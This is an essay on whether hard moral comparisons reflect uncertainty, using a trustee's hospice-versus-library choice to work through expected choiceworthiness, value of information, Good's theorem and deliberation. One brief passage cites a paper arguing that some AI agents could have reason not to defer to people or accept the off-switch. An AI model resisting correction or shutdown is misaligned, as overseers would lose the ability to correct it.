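# Hard moral comparisons treated as uncertainty: the value of finding out and the case for deferring

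## Hard comparisons and the claim that they are only uncertainty

In a hard comparison, neither of two options seems better than the other, and slightly improving one of them does not settle which is better. Standard examples include choosing between a career in law and one in music, or between a poet and a novelist for a prize. Some philosophers hold that such options have no ranking, while others hold that they have one but the person choosing does not know it. If a ranking does exist, a hard comparison is a case of uncertainty, and whoever faces one has a reason to think longer, ask other people, or even let them decide. The strength of that reason depends on how much there is to learn and whether anyone can learn it.

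Suppose a trustee must spend a bequest on either a new wing for a hospice (option A) or the rescue of a historic library whose building is failing (option B). She has visited both places, read the surveyors' reports, and knows what the money would do in each. Neither project seems better to her than the other. Then a second donor promises to add £1,000 if the gift goes to the hospice. This larger gift, A+, is better than A because it is A with a little more money, but she is still as undecided between the hospice and the library as she was before. A small improvement like this, which leaves an option otherwise unchanged, is called a sweetening.

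In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on the subject, Ruth Chang writes that a comparison always concerns some value. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, but it makes no sense to call it better full stop. The trustee's question is which project the moral reasons favour when taken together, so it does not matter that the hospice does more for the dying and the library more for scholars. Chang also separates comparing from measuring. One act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units, so the lack of a common unit for comfort and scholarship does not show that the two projects have no ranking.

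### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is the standard reason for thinking that the trustee's choice is not a tie. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, credit the argument to a 1974 work by Ronald de Sousa. In its first form it concerned preference. A person may have no preference between two very different careers, and still have none when the salary in one is slightly higher. She is then not indifferent between them, because if she were, she would prefer the one with the higher salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) mentions an earlier hint of the idea in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a version that R. Duncan Luce gave in 1958 and attributed to Howard Raiffa.

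Later writers restated the argument about value instead of preference. For the trustee it runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Premise 1 is the trustee's considered judgement, and premise 2 holds by construction. Luke Elson defends premise 3 in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* with a more everyday example. Katie, who lives in Sweden, is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better overall. If the Churchill trip cost five kronor more, it would be strange for so small a change to decide a comparison that depends on price, excitement and much else. And if Katie had come across only the more expensive version, she would have judged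 it neither better nor worse than Florida, just as she did the original. Likewise, the trustee would have found the choice just as hard if the extra £1,000 had been part of the hospice plan from the start.

Step 4 follows from what equality means. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. Step 5 combines step 4 with premise 1.

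Many philosophers conclude from step 5 that the two projects are incomparable. That conclusion depends on the further assumption that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, which Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects.

The steps from 1 to 5 are hard to fault, so anyone who thinks the trustee's projects have a ranking must reject a premise. Premise 2 is safe. If the hospice is better, premises 1 and 3 are false. If the library is better, premise 1 is false. If the two are exactly equal, premise 3 is false. If a ranking exists, one of these cases must hold, so at least one premise is false, though the trustee cannot say which.

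### Three readings of the case

On the ignorance reading, either one project is better or the two are equal, and we do not know which. Elson calls this position eliminativism because it eliminates the puzzling relation that hard comparisons seem to display and leaves only our ignorance.

Defenders of the vagueness reading think that there is no sharp fact for the trustee to have missed. John Broome is the best known of them. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, illustrates the idea with photographs of Gandhi and Churchill from the late 1920s. Gandhi has short, thinning hair spread evenly over his scalp, while Churchill has longer and thicker hair with bare patches. Which of them is balder? Constantinescu's answer is that neither "Gandhi is balder" nor its denial is true, because the word "balder" does not fix how thickness trades off against coverage. "Better" could be vague in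 the same way. If nothing fixes how much comfort for dying patients makes up for the loss of a library, then it is indeterminate which project is better. (Some philosophers take vagueness itself to be a kind of ignorance, and for them the line between these two readings blurs.)

On the third reading, the conclusion of the small-improvement argument is correct. It is false that either project is better and false that they are equally good. Joseph Raz, who made the example of the two careers famous, holds that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Chang proposes instead that they may stand in a fourth relation, parity. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and their achievements are too different for them to be exactly equal, but she thinks they are still comparable in creativity.

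### Regan's case for ignorance

Donald Regan gave the ignorance reading its fullest defence in "Value, Comparability, and Choice", a chapter of the collection that Chang's essay opens. He holds that for any two things, described fully enough for a question about their intrinsic value to make sense, either one is better or "the two are precisely equal in value" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He allows no exceptions for careers, works of art or charitable projects.

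Regan uses "value" to mean goodness as G. E. Moore understood it in 1903, a property that no description in natural terms captures. *How to Be a Moorean* (Regan 2003) explains the appeal of this unfashionable notion. A person can ask of any desire, even the most considered, whether it is worth pursuing, and no further desire can settle the question. Someone who takes the question seriously therefore needs a standard that does not depend on desire. This view makes it easier to believe that hard comparisons are hard because of ignorance. If goodness depended on what the trustee wanted, there might be nothing more to know once she found that she leaned neither way. But if goodness is independent of her desires, her indecision is a fact about her and may show little about the projects. A standard independent of desire could still have gaps, however, so it does not guarantee a complete ranking.

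Regan therefore needs other support, some of which comes from monism, the view that there is ultimately only one value. If the hospice and the library both matter for the sake of the same thing, it seems that one must have more of it or they must have the same amount. Chang thinks this inference fails. A single value can come in different qualities, as John Stuart Mill said of pleasure. The wallowing pleasure of lying in the sun differs in quality from the sharp pleasure of good news. More of a value is also not always better, since a person can be too friendly. So even if monism is true, some options could still be incomparable.

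His other argument attacks premise 1. Chang reports it in the same essay and says that it "looks fatal". All three premises seem plausible together only when the things compared are very different, such as a clarinettist's career and a lawyer's. Such comparisons are difficult to get right, so in these cases nobody is entitled to claim confidently that neither option is better. The trustee may reasonably conclude only that she is uncertain which relation holds, and that is not enough to start the small-improvement argument. Dorr and colleagues diagnose the original argument about preference in the same way, saying that people mistake having no known preference for having no preference.

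If this argument works, it removes the support for premise 1. It does not show that a ranking exists, which the ignorance reading also requires. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, have since argued for this stronger claim from the logic of comparative words, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, dispute some of their arguments.

In reply to Regan, Chang considers people who have done everything they could to find out which option is better. Suppose an appointments committee must choose between Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, a moral philosopher, solely on philosophical talent. The members study both candidates' writings, discuss them at length, canvass opinion from across the country and weigh the letters of recommendation. They calmly conclude that neither candidate is more talented, and that a slight improvement in one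 of them would not change this. Chang denies that they are reporting uncertainty. She says the length of the deliberation and the authority of the experts are positive evidence that neither candidate is better. Regan has to say that the committee and everyone else who makes such a judgement are mistaken, which is less believable the more common these judgements are. It is even less believable if it is supposed to be a conceptual truth that a ranking exists, since competent speakers do not usually overlook conceptual truths.

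The trustee who has read every report is in the same position as the committee, and anyone who holds that hard comparisons are only uncertainty must explain what she still doesn't know. Part of the explanation is that "knowing all the facts" usually means knowing the non-moral ones. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know everything about the nets and the meal and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The trustee may likewise know what each project would achieve and be uncertain only about how much each result matters morally.

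That answer only partly succeeds, because Chang's committee has deliberated about the weights as well. A defender can add that one would expect long deliberation to end without a winner if there were no ranking, but also if the ranking were too hard for the committee to make out. The failure is therefore not decisive, but it is some evidence against the second explanation, since if there were a ranking, one would expect a few careful committees to have found it and shown the others how to see it.

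### From ignorance to a probability distribution

If the trustee's trouble is uncertainty, she can treat it with the methods that people use for other uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues set these out for moral questions. Their agent has a credence, a degree of belief between zero and one, in each of several moral views. The views need not be grand theories such as utilitarianism. They can be rival opinions about a single consideration, for instance how much an irreplaceable library counts. Each view assigns every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of these figures over all the views, with each view weighted by the agent's credence in it. For option A and n views, with cᵢ for the credence in view i and CWᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of A on that view:

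EC(A) = c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + … + cₙ × CWₙ(A)

Regan's thesis is only that the two projects stand in an order, but the formula takes an average, which also requires sizes. It must make sense to say that the hospice is much better on one view and the library slightly better on another, and the sizes must be comparable from view to view. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the formula only where these conditions hold. They also note that a moral view on which some values are incomparable gives a partial ordering, which no set of numbers can represent. A trustee with some credence in such a view has no figure to put into the formula for it. We can suppose for now that all the views she takes seriously supply one.

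Let D be the choiceworthiness of A minus that of B. If D is positive, the hospice is better; if it is negative, the library is better; and if it is zero, they are equal. On the ignorance reading, D has a definite value that the trustee does not know, and her credences in the moral views give her a probability distribution over its possible values. The figures below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

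| Moral view | Credence | Choiceworthiness of A | Choiceworthiness of B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of suffering counts most | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Irreplaceable heritage counts most | 0.3 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| The two count about equally | 0.2 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The trustee thinks it exactly as likely that the hospice is better as that the library is. Now let the extra £1,000 add 0.1 to the choiceworthiness of the hospice on every view. The three values of D become +6.1, −7.9 and −0.9. None of them has changed sign, so she is no nearer to knowing which project is better. In general, if a sweetening adds s to option A, the chance that the sweetened option is better than B is

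P(D > −s) = P(D > 0) + P(−s < D ≤ 0)

The last term is the chance that D was within s of turning positive. When the trustee's uncertainty is wide compared with the sweetening, that chance is tiny. If her credences formed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 units, a sweetening of 0.1 would raise the probability that the hospice is better from 50 per cent to about 50.4 per cent. Exact equality would have zero probability, which fits her sense that the two projects are not tied.

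So ignorance can explain why sweetening fails to settle a hard comparison, but one project may have to be much better than the other without the trustee being able to tell which, even after careful study. If she had been sure that the projects differed very little at most, £1,000 might well have settled the matter. Chang's committee example is the strongest challenge to this part of the explanation, because its members could easily have missed a small difference in talent, but it is harder to believe that they missed a large one.

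### Choosing now, and paying to know

The trustee can already choose. The expected value of D is EC(A) minus EC(B), because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. With the figures above, EC(A) is 7.6 and EC(B) is 7.2, so D has an expected value of +0.4 and she should fund the hospice. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness. Their main argument is that people use the same method of decision for uncertainty about biology as for uncertainty about other subjects, and that an exception for morality would be arbitrary. They also argue that the stakes on each view matter. Suppose an agent has 51 per cent credence in a view on which one option is slightly wrong, and 49 per cent in a view on which the alternative is gravely wrong. Choosing the alternative just because it is less likely to be wrong seems reckless. In the trustee's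 case, each project has an even chance of being the better one, so her choice depends on the sizes of the possible differences.

The same rule makes sweetening matter to her choice even though it gives her no evidence about the ranking. The extra £1,000 raises the expected value of D from 0.4 to 0.5. If the expected value had been exactly zero before the increase, one extra pound would have been enough for her to choose the hospice. Real people in the trustee's position tend to stay undecided, and some philosophers take this as a sign that these people's credences are not precise numbers.

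Yet a choice that is right in expectation may still be the wrong one. The trustee who funds the hospice thinks there is a 50% chance that the library is better, and if heritage counts most, she falls short by 8 units. Suppose she could learn the sign of D before committing the money. If it is positive, she funds the hospice as planned and gains nothing from the news. If it is negative, she switches to the library and avoids the shortfall. The news can therefore improve her choice and, provided it is true, cannot make it worse. She does not need to learn the size of D or which moral view is correct, because with two options the sign is enough to pick the better one.

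She should therefore be willing, for example, to pay a consultant from the bequest or delay the building work by a month to find out, as long as she gives up less than the shortfall she can expect to avoid. The argument applies to any agent who favours one option and has some credence, however small, that the other is better. It also applies to an agent who assigns the options equal expected value, unless she is certain that they are equally good.

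## How much it is worth to find out which option is better

The trustee can work out from her credences in the three moral views how much it is worth to learn which project is better. As things stand, she will fund the hospice. If relief of suffering counts most (credence 0.5), the news only confirms her choice. If heritage counts most (credence 0.3), she switches to the library and does 8 units better. If the two count about equally (credence 0.2), she switches and does 1 unit better. Her expected gain is therefore

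0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, ignoring the cost of learning it. An extra £1,000 for the hospice was worth 0.1 units on every view, so at the same rate she should pay up to £26,000 for the answer. Finding out is worth more than six times the hospice's expected lead of 0.4 units because one project may turn out to be much better than the other.

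Inquiry seldom ends in certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Jonny, who sells ice cream, to show how to value a fallible source. He has fifty cones, each worth $1 in profit, and can hire a stall at the beach for $10. If the day is sunny he will sell every cone and make $40 after the fee, and if it rains he will sell none and lose $10. He thinks sun and rain equally likely, so hiring the stall has an expected profit of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15. A perfect forecast would save him the $10 fee whenever it was going to rain, so it is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 to him.

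If the forecaster is right only 90 per cent of the time, in either kind of weather, and Jonny hires the stall only when the forecast is for sun, he can expect 0.5 × (0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $10) = $17.50. That is $2.50 more than he would make without the forecast, so a 10 per cent error rate has halved its value. At 80 per cent accuracy, the forecast is worth nothing. After a forecast of rain, he would still have one chance in five of making $40 and four in five of losing $10. These balance exactly, so hiring the stall every time would earn him just as much on average as following the forecast.

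### Good's theorem

An unreliable forecast may be useless to Jonny, but it can't leave him worse off in expectation, since he can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in a three-page note in 1967. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given its jockey, and another given the jockey and much other evidence. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the second probability if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that gamblers who use more evidence can expect to do better. Torsell finds much the same reasoning in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s without publishing it.

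The proof takes a few lines. Let P(e) be the agent's credence that an inquiry will have the result e, and let V(o | e) be the expected value of option o given that result. Her present expected value for an option is the average of these figures over the possible results. If she chooses now, she picks one option for all of them:

value of choosing now = max over o of Σ P(e) × V(o | e)

If she inquires first, she can pick the best option for each result:

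value of choosing later = Σ P(e) × max over o of V(o | e)

The best option now, o*, will still be available after the inquiry, so whatever the result, the best option then will be at least as good as o*. Averaged over the possible results, choosing later is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth strictly more if at least one result that the agent thinks possible would make another option better than o*.

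Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total net income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state cannot lower the total, because the government could give every state the regime it would have imposed nationally. The states correspond to the possible results of the inquiry.

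The theorem rests on the idea that, for someone facing a decision, a set of credences is worth as much as the option it leads her to choose. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks this idea is the real contribution of Good and his forerunners. On this measure, the trustee gains nothing by becoming more confident that the hospice is better, because she is going to fund it anyway. She may value the peace of mind, but that is a separate benefit.

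### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem concerns free information, and Ahmed and Salow stress that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. This condition causes little trouble in practice, because the trustee can subtract the value of whatever the inquiry uses up from the value of the information, and go ahead if the result is positive.

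The inquiry must also not change what it investigates. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott later asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The trustee would make a similar mistake if her surveyors tested the library's roof so hard that it collapsed.

Good also assumed that the agent maximizes expected value. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), a paper on whether AI systems would defer to people, points out that agents with other decision rules sometimes have reason to refuse free information. For example, Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Any inquiry can turn up misleading evidence, and a sufficiently cautious agent may prefer to avoid that risk. Agents with imprecise credences can also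 have reason to refuse free information.

The last condition is that the agent must be certain that she will respond to the evidence properly. She must be sure that she will update by conditionalization, which means that after learning e her credence in any claim will equal her earlier credence in that claim given e, and that she will then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who should decline to look at the evidence because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

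Neth thinks that ordinary agents have a milder version of the prisoner's problem. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and people and machines are physical systems whose updating can go wrong. If an agent gives any probability to failing to conditionalize, there is some decision for which she should turn down free information. But this result is weak because it does not show how common such decisions are. If the trustee thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she will get the answer backwards and fund the worse project, the value of finding out drops from 2.6 units to 2.54. Doubts this small matter only when the information was worth very little to begin with.

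Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance tells you its position to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. If it is at 52, two of the three candidates are odd. So whoever looks becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Offered a bet on each answer that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if right, she will buy the losing one. She knows all this in advance, so she should not look. The example depends on the contested claim that a person can have evidence without being able to tell that she has it. That may well be true of moral experience, since someone who spends a day at a hospice might find it hard to say exactly what she learned there. But looking would harm her only if her evidence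 could be expected to mislead her about the decision she faces, as it does about odd and even numbers on the clock, and nothing suggests that the trustee's decision is like that.

### Learning from argument and reflection

In Good's proof, a person learns by making an observation and becoming certain of its result, but people seldom learn about morality that way. A trustee who reads an essay on the value of old libraries may observe nothing new about the world and end up only somewhat more inclined to think that heritage matters.

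The theorem still holds under both changes. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extended it to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain, a result that *The Value of Knowledge* also sets out. Skyrms goes further and covers cases in which the agent only thinks. He requires only that she regard the coming change in her beliefs as learning. This means that her current credence in a claim, conditional on her ending up with a credence of 0.7 in it, must be 0.7, and likewise for every other number. It follows that her present credence equals the credence she expects, on average, to end up with. An agent who meets this condition can't expect to do worse by thinking, if the thinking itself has no drawbacks.

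Some moral cases fail this condition. Suppose the trustee expects that a week with the library's most gifted fundraiser would leave her favouring the library whether or not it is the better project. She does not regard that week as learning, so the theorem gives her no reason to go. The same applies to a seminar or a book if she thinks it would sway her more by eloquence than by good reasons.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a related theorem about people who are unsure what they value. They model reflection as dividing an option into more specific ones. The trustee has thought of the hospice wing as one thing, worth 7.6 units. On reflection, she might realise that the money could pay for either private rooms or a day centre, and that one is worth 9.6 units and the other 5.6. If she had thought the wing equally likely to turn out to be either, their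 average is still 7.6, but she can now insist on the better one and gain 2 units. London and Mohseni assume a condition like Skyrms's, that her present valuation of an option equals the valuation she expects to have after more careful thought. They also assume that she thinks the more specific options might differ in value. Given both assumptions, and setting aside costs, the expected gain from refining the option she currently favours is greater than zero.

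This guarantee is stronger than Good's, which allows the gain to be zero. It also has a different source, since the trustee gained 2 units without learning anything about how the hospice compares with the library. The gain depends on her being able to choose between the finer options. If the hospice's architect will decide between the rooms and the day centre regardless of her view, distinguishing them does not give her a better option.

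### What moral information is worth

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same calculation to what they call moral information, meaning any argument, experience, intuition or other thing that ought to change a person's credence in at least one fundamental moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision she will make once she has it, minus the expected choiceworthiness of the decision she would make without it. As far as they know, decision analysts had previously valued only information about how the world will turn out. If expected choiceworthiness is the right guide to choice under moral uncertainty, nothing in the proof prevents its extension to moral information. But the extension still requires every moral view she is considering to supply figures that she can average.

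The main example is the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She could give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which she estimates would produce one extra year of healthy human life for every $100. Or she could support campaigns for cage-free eggs, which for every $100 would move 3,800 hens from cages to cage-free barns for about a year each. She is 99 per cent sure that this change in the hens' conditions has no moral value. She gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which improving one hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

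The malaria grant would yield 100,000 healthy years. The egg campaigns would yield the equivalent of 3.8 million if hens count morally, but she gives that view only 1 per cent credence, so their expected yield is 38,000 years. She should therefore choose the malaria grant. If she could find out for certain whether hens count, there would be a 99 per cent chance that she would still choose malaria and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years in expectation. At the malaria grant's rate of $100 per healthy year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the grant. If the $10 million had to cover both the research and the grant, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of it on finding out.

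No research would make her certain, so MacAskill and colleagues next suppose that she studies the philosophical literature on animals and adopts whichever answer has the stronger arguments. They assume that her probability of reaching the right answer is the same whether or not hens count. The results depend heavily on that probability.

| Reliability of the literature | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence that hens count if it does | Value of consulting it |
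|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

After a 90 per cent reliable verdict that the hens count, she would still be more than 90 per cent sure that they do not, but she should switch the grant to them because the benefit would be 38 times as large if they did. A 70 per cent reliable verdict in their favour would not raise her credence enough to change the grant.

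The point at which the literature stops being worth consulting lies between the last two rows, and it is easy to find. Let r be its reliability. If the foundation switches whenever the literature favours the hens, it gains 3.8 million years with probability 0.01r, and it gives up 100,000 years with probability 0.01r + 0.99(1 − r). The net gain in healthy years is

38,000r − 100,000 × (0.01r + 0.99(1 − r)) = 136,000r − 99,000

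This is zero when r = 99/136, or about 73 per cent. Above that level, every extra percentage point of reliability is worth 1,360 years, or $136,000. Below it, she should ignore the literature and fund malaria nets.

The value of information can also be measured in time. Sophie, in the same chapter, can become a lawyer and improve the lives of twenty-two relatives by 30 per cent each, or work for a charity and save a hundred lives in poor countries. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and gives 5 per cent credence to their mattering equally. Law has an expected value of 660 units and charity work 595. If the two kinds of benefit do matter equally, charity work is better by 9,340 units, so learning the truth is worth 5 per cent of that, or 467 units. A career in law produces 16.5 units a year over forty years,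 so the information is worth about 28 years of legal work. If she had to take the time for study out of those forty years, she should be willing to give up to 41 per cent of them, a little over sixteen years, for certainty about how to use the rest.

MacAskill and colleagues do not recommend sixteen years of moral philosophy. That is the most study the information would be worth to Sophie, and she might learn most of what she needs in two or three years. People also tend to do most of their good later in their careers, so a late start would lose more good than the calculation assumes, and long study can rule out some careers. They admit that they invented the credences in both examples and reduced the moral possibilities to two, although they think the foundation's figures could roughly have represented the outlook of a real funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, at one time. They draw only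 a modest conclusion, that moral information can be worth a large share of a person's resources, yet foundations usually pick a cause and spend almost nothing on investigating whether it is the right one.

The invented credences matter more here than in most examples. In the foundation's case, almost all the value of perfect information comes from a 1 per cent credence in one view. If that credence were half a per cent, the information would be worth half as much, and few people could say which figure better describes how confident they are. The trustee's calculation is less sensitive to the exact numbers, because her credences are spread more evenly and the result doesn't depend heavily on any single small one.

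### Why near-ties are worth investigating

A source that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing to the foundation but would be worth a good deal to the trustee. Suppose it tells her which project is better and is right with probability r, whichever project that is. By the same reasoning as before, following it is worth 5.6r − 3 units more to her than funding the hospice regardless. That is positive when r exceeds about 54 per cent, and at 70 per cent it comes to 0.92 units, or £9,200 at the earlier rate. Weak evidence is enough to change her choice because the two projects have nearly the same expected value. If their expected values were equal, any source that did better than chance would be worth something.

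This is an instance of a general result. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* proves that, under quite general conditions, a source of information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between her options, and worth less the more strongly she prefers one of them.

A bell curve shows how fast the value falls. Suppose the trustee's uncertainty about D, the choiceworthiness of the hospice minus that of the library, follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If m is positive, she gains from the truth only when D is negative. Averaging those gains over the curve gives

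value of perfect information = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The same formula applies when m is negative, in which case she would fund the library. With s = 10, perfect information is worth 3.99 units at an exact tie. If a sweetening of one unit, ten times the second donor's £1,000, breaks the tie in the hospice's favour, the information is still worth 3.51 units.

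A small sweetening of one of two tied options can settle which option the trustee should take if she chooses now, while leaving nearly all of her reason to inquire. It lowers the value of finding out which option is better by about half the amount added. This is because she is sure of the extra money if she chooses now, but if she inquires first, there is about an even chance that she will choose the other option and lose it.

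Her reaction to the sweetening even gives a rough idea of how much she should pay. The second donor's £1,000 raised the probability that the hospice is better from 50 per cent to only about 50.4 per cent. That small shift implies a standard deviation of about 10 units, which in turn implies that the answer is worth about 4 units, or £40,000. Had the same £1,000 raised the probability to 54 per cent, the answer would be worth only about £4,000. On the ignorance reading, then, the less a sweetening does to settle a comparison, the more it is worth to learn the ranking. (The inference fails if she is unmoved for some other reason, for instance because there is no ranking.)

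A choice that feels like a toss-up can still be worth more thought, though people often assume otherwise. It isn't worth much for two similar brands of tinned tomatoes, because neither can be much better than the other. With s = 0.1, the formula gives a value of 0.04 units at a tie. It is worth more for the trustee, whose options are level only because large considerations on each side happen to balance. Sophie's careers are also close in expected value, at 660 and 595. She is 95 per cent sure which is better, but inquiry is still worth a lot to her because, if she is wrong, the difference could be very large.

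### Only resolvable uncertainty counts

The figure of 3.99 units is the price of certainty, which nobody can sell the trustee. What she can buy is a signal that bears on D, such as a report from an ethics adviser, with some correlation r between the signal and the truth. (From here on r is a correlation, not a probability of being right.) After the report, her expected value for D will move up or down from m. If the signal and D are jointly normal, the possible new values form a bell curve with standard deviation r × s. Only this movement can change her choice, so the value of the signal is given by the same formula with r × s in place of s. For s = 10 the results are:

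| Expected lead of one option (m) | Value of perfect information | Value of a signal with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 0.06 |

A signal with a correlation of 0.3 is weak. When the two projects are tied, it points to the better one only about 60 per cent of the time, and it reduces the standard deviation of the trustee's uncertainty only from 10 units to 9.5. Yet it is worth 1.20 units to her, or £12,000. Pettigrew notes that an inquiry may only move a person's confidence from 50 per cent to 49 or 51. When two options are level, even a change that small can make one of them the better choice.

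As the options move away from a tie, the weak signal loses value much faster than perfect information does. The signal is worth 30 per cent as much as perfect information when m is 0, 22 per cent when m is 1 and 3 per cent when m is 5. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* proves that this ratio is highest at indifference, for normally distributed uncertainty and a standard model of risk aversion.

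The trustee's resolvable uncertainty is the part of her uncertainty that an available inquiry could be expected to remove, and the formula measures it by r × s. The rest may be large and may trouble her, but it gives her no reason to inquire. A second trustee might have the same credences but have already heard everything anyone has to say about hospices and libraries. Her s would also be 10, but her r would be zero, so further study would have no value. If Regan is right about Chang's appointments committee, its members may have been in this position, with a ranking to discover but no way left to discover it.

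Inquiries also differ in which part of the uncertainty they remove. In the example of the trustee with three moral views, learning everything was worth 2.6 units. If she can find out only whether heritage counts most, there is a 0.3 chance that the answer is yes, in which case she switches and gains 8 units. If the answer is no, she stays with the hospice. That inquiry is worth 2.4 units, nearly as much as learning everything. If she can find out only whether the two considerations count about equally, she has a 0.2 chance of gaining 1 unit, so the inquiry is worth 0.2. She should spend her time on the question whose answer could reveal a large mistake, even if the other is easier to settle.

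London and Mohseni prove a rule for refining one's options that also works for gathering evidence. She should continue as long as the expected gain from the next step is at least its cost, provided each step costs the same and is expected to bring less than the one before. Advisers' reports follow this pattern when her options are tied. If each report has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth and the reports' errors are independent, the first is worth 1.20 units, a second adds 0.42 and a third adds 0.29. If each report costs £3,500, or 0.35 units, she should commission two.

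Further from a tie, the gains need not shrink, and judging each source by itself can be a mistake. The foundation gains nothing from one source that is 70 per cent reliable. But if two such sources with independent errors both favoured the hens, its head's credence that hens count would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. That is enough to change the grant, and it makes the pair worth about $920,000. If she considered only the value of the first source alone, she would never consult it. The calculation requires independent errors, and two philosophers who rely on the same argument are closer to one source than to two.

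## Deliberating, asking and deferring

The trustee can try to find out which project is better by thinking longer or by asking someone, or she can let someone else decide. If she deliberates, she works out more of what follows from her existing beliefs, which takes time. If she asks, she treats another person's verdict as evidence and still makes the choice herself. Besides paying any fee, she has to judge how far to trust him. If she defers, his verdict settles the choice, even if she would have decided otherwise after hearing it. Deferring saves her the effort of weighing what he says, but she can no longer overrule him.

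### What thinking can add

Deliberation does not obviously supply any information. In the standard theory, an agent changes her credences only when she learns something, and the laws of probability require her to be certain of every logical truth and to have drawn every consequence of her evidence. An agent who met this standard would gain nothing by thinking. In terms of Good's theorem, her inquiry would have only one possible result, so choosing later would be worth exactly as much as choosing now. Even on moral questions, such as how much an irreplaceable library counts, she would already know everything that reflection alone can show, so more reflection would not help her.

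Real people fall far short of this. A chess player can see every piece and knows all the rules, so the position already determines whether a sacrifice wins. She may still give it a one-in-three chance of working, then raise that to nine in ten after some analysis, with no new evidence about the board. Good called these dynamic probabilities. The trustee may be in a similar situation. She believes that losing a collection matters less if copies survive, and she has read in the catalogue that other libraries hold copies of many of the books. If she has never connected these two things, doing so can change how much she values the library without any new information about it.

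The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for deciding when to think. In work published in 1991 they defined the value of a computation as the improvement it can be expected to bring to a decision, minus its cost. Let b be the agent's present beliefs and b′ the beliefs she might have after a computation c. Then

VOC(c) = Σ P(b′ | c) × max over o of V(o | b′) − max over o of V(o | b) − cost(c)

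This is Good's comparison between choosing later and choosing now, applied to thinking instead of observing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the rule to AI systems, states that the agent should keep performing the most valuable computation until none has a positive value, and then act. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, notes their assumption that the agent knows what each action will lead to but not how good that outcome is. The same is true of a trustee who has read all the surveyors' reports.

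Suppose spending an evening thinking about what the copies preserve would change the library's score on the heritage view from 12 to either 10 or 14, and she thinks these equally likely. At 14, the library's expected choiceworthiness would rise from 7.2 to 7.8. She would switch from the hospice, which stands at 7.6, and gain 0.2 units. At 10, she would stay with the hospice. The evening is therefore worth 0.1 units, or £1,000, before she subtracts its cost. If it could move the score only to 11 or 13, the library would reach 7.5 at most, and the evening would be worth nothing.

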